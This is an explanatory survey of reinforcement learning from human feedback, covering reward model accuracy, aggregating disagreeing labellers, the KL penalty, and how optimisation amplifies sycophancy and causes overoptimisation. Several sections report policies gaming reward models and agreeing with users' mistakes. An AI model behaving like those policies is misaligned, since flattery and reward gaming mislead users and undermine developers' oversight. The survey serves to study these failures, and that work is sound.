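Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the held-out group. (An appendix swaps these figures, apparently by mistake.) The small drop suggests that the reward models learned more than the habits of particular people. But the held-out labellers had passed the same screening test as the others, so the experiment doesn't show how well a reward model would predict the wider public's choices.

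The reward model's accuracy was 72.4%, and InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. The model therefore predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice would have.

Even a perfect model could have predicted at most about 73% of the choices if all the disagreements came from evenly matched options, or about 84% if they all came from random mistakes.

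### What average accuracy misses

Developers measure the reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers much like those it learned from. Reinforcement learning then steers the policy towards whatever scores highest, which can include very unusual answers.

Suppose one in every 1,000 of the starting model's answers has some odd feature that earns it a far higher score than it deserves. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the error can lower the reward model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is too little for a developer to notice. But if a program draws 1,000 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, the batch has a 63% chance of containing an overrated answer, and if it does, the program will probably keep one. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In 256,000 episodes, the starting model would write about 256 of these answers,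 and each one would make the policy more likely to write others like it.

Accuracy also counts every wrong prediction equally. It records one mistake whether the reward model scores a slightly worse answer 0.1 points above the better one or a terrible answer 5 points above it, but the second mistake pushes the policy much harder in the wrong direction.

Christiano and colleagues saw a version of this in the game Pong. When they collected all their comparisons at the start, the predictor learned only part of the true reward. In some runs the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The early clips came from an untrained player, so they contained little skilled play for people to judge. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes.

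Developers of language models more often limit how far the policy can move from a reference model. Stiennon and colleagues write that one purpose of the penalty for moving away is to keep the policy's answers similar to those the reward model has seen. How far optimisation can go before the answers get worse depends on the size of that penalty.

A reward model can score well on standard tests and still have the same kind of weakness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that one earlier model, based on Google's Gemma 2, scored 94.3% on RewardBench, a widely used test of whether a model gives the better of two answers a higher score. On the hard part of another test, RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more appealing style, the same model picked the better answer only 42.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Among 31 open reward models, those that scored above 90 on RewardBench didn't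 reliably do better on newer tests than those that scored about 80.

### Better labels and more of them

The Skywork researchers blamed these weaknesses mainly on the data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public collections, many of them labelled by language models. They kept the standard Bradley–Terry loss and focused on deciding which labels to trust.

In the first stage, people carefully checked a small set of pairs. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked ones as examples. After each of eight rounds, the researchers tested a reward model against the human labels and looked for new pairs like the ones it had got wrong. This stage covered about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining tens of millions without further human checking.

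The researchers tested the parts of this process in smaller experiments:

- **More unchecked data.** Adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on the model they had started with.
- **Filtering by language models alone.** This raised the average test score by 0.1 points in one round, which could be chance.
- **Filtering by people.** This raised it by 2.3 points.
- **Language models with human examples.** Showing the language models similar human-checked pairs gained 0.9 points over using them alone.

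The final 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 26 million pairs, averaged 85.8 across seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. An experimental version reached 88.6 by also using discarded pairs with their labels reversed. The gains varied across tests. On the test built from ordinary people's choices between answers, the two versions scored 77.3 and 79.8, so both failed to predict at least a fifth of the choices.

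The method also makes people's influence on the policy less direct. InstructGPT's reward model learned from human labels, while most of the labels behind Skywork's model came from language models or older datasets. People shaped those labels mainly by supplying examples and showing where the reward model was wrong.

### Values from pretraining

A reward model is influenced by both the labels and the existing tendencies of the language model it starts as. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

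In an earlier study, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The new tests showed the same pattern more widely. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively higher, while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The original language models already differed in this way before they were turned into reward models.

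To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

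A likely explanation is that few labellers compare answers that differ on whether love matters more than freedom. Where the labels don't cover a question, the reward model's scores depend on what it learned from pretraining text. The people who wrote that text then influence the reward, although nobody asked them to judge anything. The reference model also starts from pretraining, so keeping the trained model close to it won't necessarily correct the bias.

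These tests used one-word answers and measured the reward models' scores, so they don't show how much the bias would change the full answers of a policy trained with those reward models. The effect of much larger datasets is also unclear. Christian and colleagues found a striking gap between two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, but the training method was designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities and may have preserved its biases too.

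## Fitting one reward model to people who disagree

A reward model gives each answer a single score, even if the people whose labels it learned from want different things.

InstructGPT's researchers claimed only to have shown that RLHF can fit a model to a specific group of people for a specific use. They wrote that no system can be "aligned to everyone's preferences at once". They also doubted that the average labeller's preference is always the right target, and suggested that labellers from a minority group might deserve more weight when a text mainly affects that group. But they weighted every label equally when they trained their reward model.

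### Two groups and one score

Suppose answer A is a technical explanation and answer B is a plain one. Specialists, who make up 60% of users, value A at 0.8 and B at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other users value A at 0 and B at 1. Each person compares the two answers once and chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, with the difference in value multiplied by 5.

| Group | Share | Value of A | Value of B | 5 × difference | Chance of choosing A |
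|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 60% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 88.1% |
| Others | 40% | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0.7% |
| All users | 100% | 0.48 | 0.64 | | 53.1% |

The reward model has no information about who made each choice. Because A wins 53.1% of comparisons, the model learns to score A about 0.12 higher than B. Reinforcement learning then favours A, even though B is worth more to the average user.

The error arises because how often people choose an option doesn't fully reflect how strongly they prefer it. The specialists' preference for A is worth 0.4 and moves their choices 38 percentage points away from 50%. The others' preference for B is two and a half times as strong, but it moves their choices only 49 points, because they can't choose B more than 100% of the time.

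Labels from more people wouldn't solve this, because the reward model already predicts the pooled choices perfectly. Suppose instead that every user values A at 0.525 and B at 0.5. A would again win 53.1% of comparisons, but now A would also be the better answer on average. If each person makes only one comparison, no algorithm can tell these two populations apart.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. This slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who need the money.

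### Reward learning as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the person's income. They prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that in this setting scores each answer by its average win rate against the others.

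*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that once training has reduced the loss as far as it can, ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. At that point, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer must equal the actual one, because if the prediction were too low, raising that answer's score would reduce the loss further. A higher score also always means a higher predicted win rate against the same set of answers.

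With two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote. With three or more, the ranking of A and B can depend on which other answers people compare them with. Suppose the developer adds answer C, a clumsier version of B. Specialists value C at 0.2 and everyone else values it at 0.8.

| Answer | Average value | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
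| A | 0.48 | | 53% | 58% | 55% |
| B | 0.64 | 47% | | 73% | 60% |
| C | 0.44 | 42% | 27% | | 35% |

The reward model now scores B about 0.12 above A, although nobody has changed their mind about either. B moves ahead because annotators prefer B to C more often than they prefer A to C. The change happens to favour the answer with the higher average value, but it would have favoured A if C had been a clumsier version of A.

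This matters for language models because they often produce several versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide which answers count as close.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the specialists claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 46% and A would come first again.

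Developers who collect several labels for each pair often keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A beats both B and C, so it would return to first place. In this example, paying for more labels and then discarding the minority's votes would make the result worse.

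*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing each person's label instead of a combined one. It also warns that when labels are combined, a model gets the same reward for a decisive choice whether labellers largely agreed or were divided.

The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can score answer A below answer B even when every labeller prefers A. The proof does not show how often this happens.

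Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and the average value give the same ranking when disagreement is equally wide and has the same pattern for every answer. The Borda ranking is less reliable when some answers divide people much more than others, as A does here.

Average value isn't the only reasonable goal. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme likes and dislikes, which hurts the low-income students but stops a few people with extreme views from deciding the outcome. It tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable, though critics complain these can be bland.

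### Distortion

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average value can be lost by fitting one reward model to people who disagree. They describe the reward model as the preferences of a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain everyone's choices but may not match any real person's tastes.

They divide the highest average value any policy could achieve by the average value the trained policy achieves. In the two-answer example, the trained policy always gives A if it is unconstrained, so the ratio is 0.64/0.48, or 1.33. Their measure, a method's distortion, is the largest such ratio over all possible populations.

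The results depend on the multiplier in the choice rule, η, which was 5 in the example. A higher η means that people more reliably choose the answer they value more. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β.) Most of the bounds use the quantity

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

If people choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, η is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34.

| Method | Policy free to move away from the reference model | Policy kept close to the reference model |
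|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning from human feedback | D | D |
| RLHF | More than D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with η, or without limit if the pairs are chosen in certain ways |

For η = 4.6, D² is about 5.5, so in the worst case RLHF with no penalty for moving away from the reference model might achieve less than a fifth of the possible average value. Nash learning would achieve at least 43%.

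#### Why some loss is unavoidable

Gölz and colleagues prove the lower bound with a population whose choices don't show which answer has the highest average value. Suppose η is 5 and there are many possible answers. About 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The first group almost always chooses the special answer, and the rest choose against it only slightly more than half the time, so every comparison splits 50–50. A developer can only guess which answer is special, although its average value is about two and a half times that of any other.

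If each person made several comparisons, a more elaborate method might detect that a few people always choose the same answer. RLHF and Nash learning do not use information about who made which comparison, so the lower bound still applies to them.

#### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game in which two policies each write an answer and the pooled preferences determine which one wins, instead of reducing those preferences to a single score. The aim is a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. Voting theorists call this rule "maximal lotteries". If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the best policy mixes all three answers.

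Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee than RLHF, but it can do worse for some populations. In the two-answer example, a majority prefers A, so Nash learning chooses it, as RLHF does. After the developer adds C, a majority still prefers A to each of the other answers, so Nash learning still chooses A. RLHF switches to B and does better, because B has a higher average value than A.

### What the worst case leaves out

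These bounds assume that people's values fit on a common scale from 0 to 1 and that everyone has the same η. In practice, someone may choose more consistently because they are more careful rather than because they care more. The analysis also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real reward model applies what it learned from one prompt to others.

Distortion is a ratio, so it can be large even when the loss in value is small. In the 50–50 example, the best answer has an average value of only 0.025, and choosing another one loses about 0.015. The two-answer example has a much lower ratio, 1.33, but a larger loss, 0.16.

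The exponential result for RLHF requires a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues imagine three answers, A, B and C. Most people love A, but the reference model almost never writes it. The policy must stay close to the reference model, so it can only write B or C. Most people value B slightly, while C is worthless to nearly everyone but loved by a tiny minority. Nearly all the comparisons involve A, so the reward model learns how B and C each do against A but very little about how they compare with each other. The minority's choices raise C's score above B's, and the policy writes C almost every time.

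Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. (Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.) They study a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. If the answers people compare come from the reference model, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to η, as Nash learning's does. A mismatch increases the loss, but the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

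InstructGPT probably had a fairly small mismatch, because most of the answers its labellers ranked came from models trained by imitation, much like its reference model. A developer who reuses a public dataset of other models' answers could have a much larger mismatch.

There is little evidence on how large the loss is in ordinary use. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, simulated a group of people with language models. Standard RLHF disagreed with the group's true average preferences 12% of the time. A different loss function, which in effect considers only which answer wins and not by how much, reduced this to 8%. The method is guaranteed to find the right ranking under certain assumptions. Those assumptions must exclude some populations like the specialists and non-specialists, because one comparison per person can't reveal which answer such a population values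 more on average.

### Asking each person more

Repeated choices by the same person can reveal how much that person cares. A specialist who made the same comparison many times would choose A about 88% of the time, and a non-specialist would choose B more than 99% of the time. The Bradley–Terry rule converts these rates back into differences of 0.4 and 1.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) calculates how many repeated comparisons a developer would need from each person. When the gap between two average values is ten times smaller, a simple method can need about a hundred times as many repeats. The paper's better methods need only a fixed number of extra repeats each time the gap shrinks tenfold, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this rate of growth.

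Even a few repeats may be hard to get. In January 2024, Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The calculation also assumes that each repeat is a fresh choice. People who remember their first answer will probably repeat it, which makes a weak preference look strong.

A developer can also ask each person about more than one pair. Halpern and colleagues report that under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the kinds of people in a population and how common each kind is. With only one comparison per person, a developer can't tell a population that doesn't care from one evenly split between strong opposing views. How long someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

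### Reward models that show disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. One version predicts an average and a spread. An answer that some people love and others hate should get a wide spread.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The reward model's input did not show which set a label came from. In the version that predicts an average and a spread, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores after training on only the helpfulness labels, and 77% after training on only the harmlessness labels. After training on both sets, the share fell to 53%, so the model's predictions reflected the conflict between the two sets.

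The researchers then tested the models on safe and harmful replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. The best of the new models did so 13.4% of the time when the researchers judged each reply by the bottom end of its range of scores. That model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

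The improvement came from this cautious way of using the scores. When the researchers used the average of the range instead, the same model scored the harmful reply higher 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did.

If the model had learned the true range of values, the cautious rule would also choose B over A in the two-answer example. Everyone values B at 0.4 or more, while 40% of people value A at 0. But the model can't learn that range from one comparison per person on a single pair. It has to infer the range from patterns across many answers and from assumptions about how values vary.

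### Different answers for different people

If a chatbot knew who the specialists were, it could give them A and everyone else B. The average value would be 0.88, compared with 0.64 for the best single answer.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy that takes account of the groups a user belongs to. The groups can overlap, and each person needs to make only one comparison. The policy achieves the best possible worst-case bound on distortion, D, for every group at once. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the policy is free to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1, meaning no loss.

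They tested the method on choices simulated from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Under each method, they measured the distortion for whichever of six groups fared worst. It averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning, compared with 1.12 for serving the coffees at random. Nash learning raised the average value for the whole population but lowered it for several groups.

The simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, so η was infinite and the theory guaranteed nothing. The measured losses were still modest, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all the answers a chatbot might write. The researchers had also seen some of the data before they picked the groups.

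Group membership is useful only if it helps predict what people want. The InstructGPT paper also suggested models for particular groups, but warned that someone would have to decide whose preferences to use and that such models could still affect people outside the group.

### Collecting preferences from a wider population

All these methods need data from people who differ. PRISM, the dataset of scores for chatbots' answers, covers people from 75 countries, but more than 40% live in the United States or Britain. For SPICA, one of the datasets listed in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), people from four American groups, defined by political party and religious attendance, judged scenarios taken from PRISM.

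Recruiting different people isn't enough if they all see similar answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, to choose between answers that expressed different values. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people and leaned heavily towards secular values and self-expression.

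Only 15% of the sets of four answers drawn from a model in the usual way included one that reflected traditional values, so a labeller who wanted such an answer usually couldn't choose one. Asking the model to write four answers representing "diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Standard training methods then learned each kind of preference much better, which they had struggled to do even from the PRISM dataset.

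Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so developers can see where people disagree.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, cover more countries by starting from an existing values survey. They selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. Language models then turned each person's survey answers into everyday questions, each with one reply the person would probably prefer and one they wouldn't. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs.

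Models trained on these pairs came closer to the values of the target country, and people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the models' answers more typical of their own country's values. But the original respondents never saw the replies, so each label is a language model's prediction of which reply they would have chosen. The researchers trained a separate model for each country they tested, so each model still pooled the preferences of 100 people who could disagree with one another.

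## Optimising the model against the reward model

The last step of training penalises the model for moving away from the reference model. The size of this penalty largely determines how far a mild preference among labellers grows into a strong tendency in the finished model.

### The objective

After the policy writes an answer y to a prompt x, the training program computes the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

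Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy's probability of writing the answer, π_ref is the reference model's probability of writing it, and β, the KL coefficient, sets the weight of the penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to write the answer, the logarithm is 2.3. With β at 0.1, the answer loses 0.23 points.

The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence between the two models, so training tries to maximise

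average score − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence, measured in nats, is 0 when the two models match and grows as they separate. A method called best-of-n illustrates the scale. It draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score, which moves the distribution of answers by log n − (n − 1)/n nats. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers moves it by about 6 nats, and keeping the best of 60,000 moves it by about 10.

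Two training runs with the same β can end up at quite different distances from the reference model, so for some experiments Ziegler and colleagues set a target distance and let β vary. The target was 10 nats when they trained a model to continue stories in a happy tone and 6 nats for vivid descriptions. The program raised β by up to 2% per adjustment when the policy was too far from the reference model and lowered it when the policy was too close.

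The penalty also keeps the text readable. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it and rewarded positive sentiment alone, the policy wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". Their labellers judged only the style of a story's continuation, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty discourages the policy from giving the same answer every time, too.

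### The ideal solution

If the program could choose any probabilities it liked, the best policy would be

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by exp(score/β), and dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To see why no policy does better, one can rewrite the objective for a single prompt as

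β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy can't affect the first term. The second is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the policy equals π*.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the model can agree with it or correct it. Labellers prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time, which the Bradley–Terry model turns into a score gap of 0.5. The reference model agrees 30% of the time, so its odds of agreeing are 0.30 to 0.70, or 0.43. The ideal policy multiplies those odds by exp(0.5/β).

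| β | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Policy agrees | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1 | 30% | 0 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 54% | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 7.39 | 76% | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 98% | 1.11 |

The multiplier equals the labellers' odds of preferring agreement, 62 to 38, at β = 1, and those odds raised to the fourth power at β = 0.25. Stronger optimisation therefore turns a modest majority among labellers into near-uniform behaviour, even though 38% of their choices favoured the correction.

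The penalty does little to prevent this, as the last column shows. Going from 30% agreement to 100% would take only 1.2 nats, a fraction of the 6 to 10 that Ziegler and colleagues allowed. A limit that lets a model learn a new style therefore also lets it reverse its behaviour on a yes-or-no matter.

Training only approximates the ideal policy. Ziegler and colleagues could calculate the ideal for a small model with a known reward, and found that their policy fell well short of it after 2 million episodes. Longer training closed most of the gap. For summaries, they set β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, after rescaling the scores to have a standard deviation of 1 across the reference model's answers. At values this low, even small score differences would strongly affect the ideal policy.

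### When optimisation amplifies sycophancy

The example shows how training can produce sycophancy. (OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 for this fault.) Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the ideal policy shows more of a given behaviour than the reference model. They prove that

change in the behaviour's rate = Cov(behaviour, exp(r/β)) / Z

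where the covariance is taken over the reference model's answers. (They use β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so their formula looks slightly different.) In words, optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when the reference model's answers that show it tend to have larger values of exp(score/β).

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where p is how often the reference model shows the behaviour, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(score/β) for answers with and without it. In the example at β = 1, the change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.65/1.19, or 0.11, so agreement rises from 30% to 41%.

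Because of the factor p(1 − p), training has little to amplify in a model that almost never endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues say that a confident reference model effectively escapes the problem. This holds for moderate optimisation, but less so as β falls. If the reference model endorsed the false belief only 0.1% of the time, the same score gap would raise this to 0.7% at β = 0.25 and 13% at β = 0.1.

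When optimisation is weak, only average scores matter, so agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, a few extreme scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.5, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 4. Agreeing answers then average 0.04. At β = 1, agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. At β = 0.5, it rises to 83%, almost all of it from the rare answers that score 4. A developer who compared only the averages would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

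Shapira and colleagues also trace the score gap back to the labels. If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the labellers' average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction are above zero. Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose labellers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where that answer is dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so weak optimisation would make the policy agree slightly less.

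#### How often real reward models favour agreement

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken user to factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers with instructions to endorse the mistake and 64 with instructions to correct it and stay accurate. Several publicly available reward models then scored all 128.

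On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models gave a higher average score to answers that agreed with the user's mistake than to answers that corrected it. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer.

The researchers then checked whether these gaps predicted behaviour. They had an instruction-tuned model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As N grew, the chosen answer became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. This is stronger evidence than the scores alone, because the researchers had measured the gaps on answers from a different model. Training the instruction-tuned model with PPO also produced a more sycophantic model, although comparing two finished models can't isolate the cause.

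The 30–40% figure comes from prompts written to contain a mistaken belief and answers that a model wrote to specification, so it doesn't show how often ordinary chatbot users get sycophantic replies. The theory assumes unlimited labels, a separate and freely adjustable score for each answer, and training that reaches the ideal policy. A real reward model makes errors on unfamiliar answers, and those errors could strengthen or reverse the predicted change.

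Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the worked example, the right penalty is 0.5, which cancels the score gap and returns agreement to 30%. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy already in the reference model. They prove that this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. A developer would need a program that reliably detects agreement, including agreement conveyed through a slanted choice of facts. The policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes too.

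They also suspect, but haven't tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers.

### Overoptimisation

In the sycophancy example, the reward model represents the labellers' preferences correctly, and optimisation exaggerates them. Overoptimisation is a different failure, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, because the policy has learned to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

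Stiennon and colleagues observed this with real labellers. They trained a series of policies to summarise Reddit posts, using a different β for each, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries that Reddit users had written. Light optimisation made labellers like the summaries more. As the policies moved further from the reference model, labellers' approval fell short of the reward model's predictions, then dropped. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

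Fixed formulas can have the same fault as learned reward models. Before RLHF, researchers often trained summarisers on ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE instead of the reward model, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

#### The shape of the curve

Measuring this curve precisely takes a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against them. They could then score every policy with the 6-billion-parameter model, without collecting human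 judgements.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the judge's score followed these curves closely:

- **Best-of-n:** gain = d(a − b d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** gain = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. A larger a means faster early gains, and a larger b means an earlier and steeper fall. Best-of-n reaches its highest quality at d = a/(2b) and loses the whole gain at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses the whole gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The researchers fitted the best-of-n curve for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

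Gao and colleagues attribute the curve to two kinds of error. The first is random noise in the scores. If scoring errors vary as much as true quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Such noise makes gains smaller than the reward model predicts, but can't make quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second kind, which is error on answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

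Larger reward models and more labels both delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but it reached its peak at almost the same distance from the reference model.

When Gao and colleagues varied β, the strength of the KL penalty, the judge's score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a higher β had the same effect as stopping training sooner. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance but requires more training steps. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the other training settings, so neither position is settled. In either case, a developer still has to decide how far the policy should move.

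KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning requires far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain in score. Gao and colleagues' explanation is that best-of-n searches close to the starting model, while each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy that the previous step produced.

The simulated judge was a neural network built on the same family of models as the reward models trained on its labels, so both may have missed the same flaws. Its labels were also always consistent, unlike those of real labellers. The finding that quality rises and then falls is better supported than any particular constant, since Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern with people.

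The textbook calls overoptimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF, because a learned reward only approximates what people want. Developers can still delay it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines the scores of several reward models, which helps when one model overrates an answer and the others don't. Reward models trained on the same biased labels will tend to share the bias, so combining them helps less.

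### How much more labels help

More labels should allow more optimisation before quality falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive how much more. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√(smaller of log M and K)

The argument assumes that each possible answer's quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution. On average, the best of 100 draws is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above, and the best of 10,000 is 3.85 above, so each tenfold increase in draws adds less than the last. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so they can't identify an answer better than the best of 2M draws. The KL limit restricts the gain in a similar way, because picking the best of n answers uses about log n nats.

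Going from 100,000 to 1 million comparisons therefore raises the ceiling by a factor of √(13.8/11.5), or about 10%. That calculation omits p, the proportion of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, which multiplies M inside the logarithm in the full formula. If p were one in a thousand, the same tenfold increase would raise the ceiling by about 20%. A smaller p means the developer started with fewer useful comparisons, so each addition has a larger effect.

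The formula also suggests that a developer with ten times as many comparisons can raise the KL limit by about 2.3 nats. A smaller increase would waste some of the labels, and a larger one would risk overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of the judge's comparisons. For each one, they searched for the number of candidates, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest quality. With the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

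Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the smallest model learned from noisy labels. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the square root. The researchers increased M by adding new prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the result may not apply to a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts. They left human labels and training a policy to future work.

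If the pattern holds for people, a company that already has 100,000 comparisons would gain more from better labels than from another 900,000 comparisons of the same quality.

### When the score rises for the wrong reason

The optimiser maximises whatever number the developers give it, as a bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code showed. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would usually have produced gibberish. But it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy still wrote natural English while it was trained towards the lowest scores. Under the labelling rules, people gave very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening of the story.

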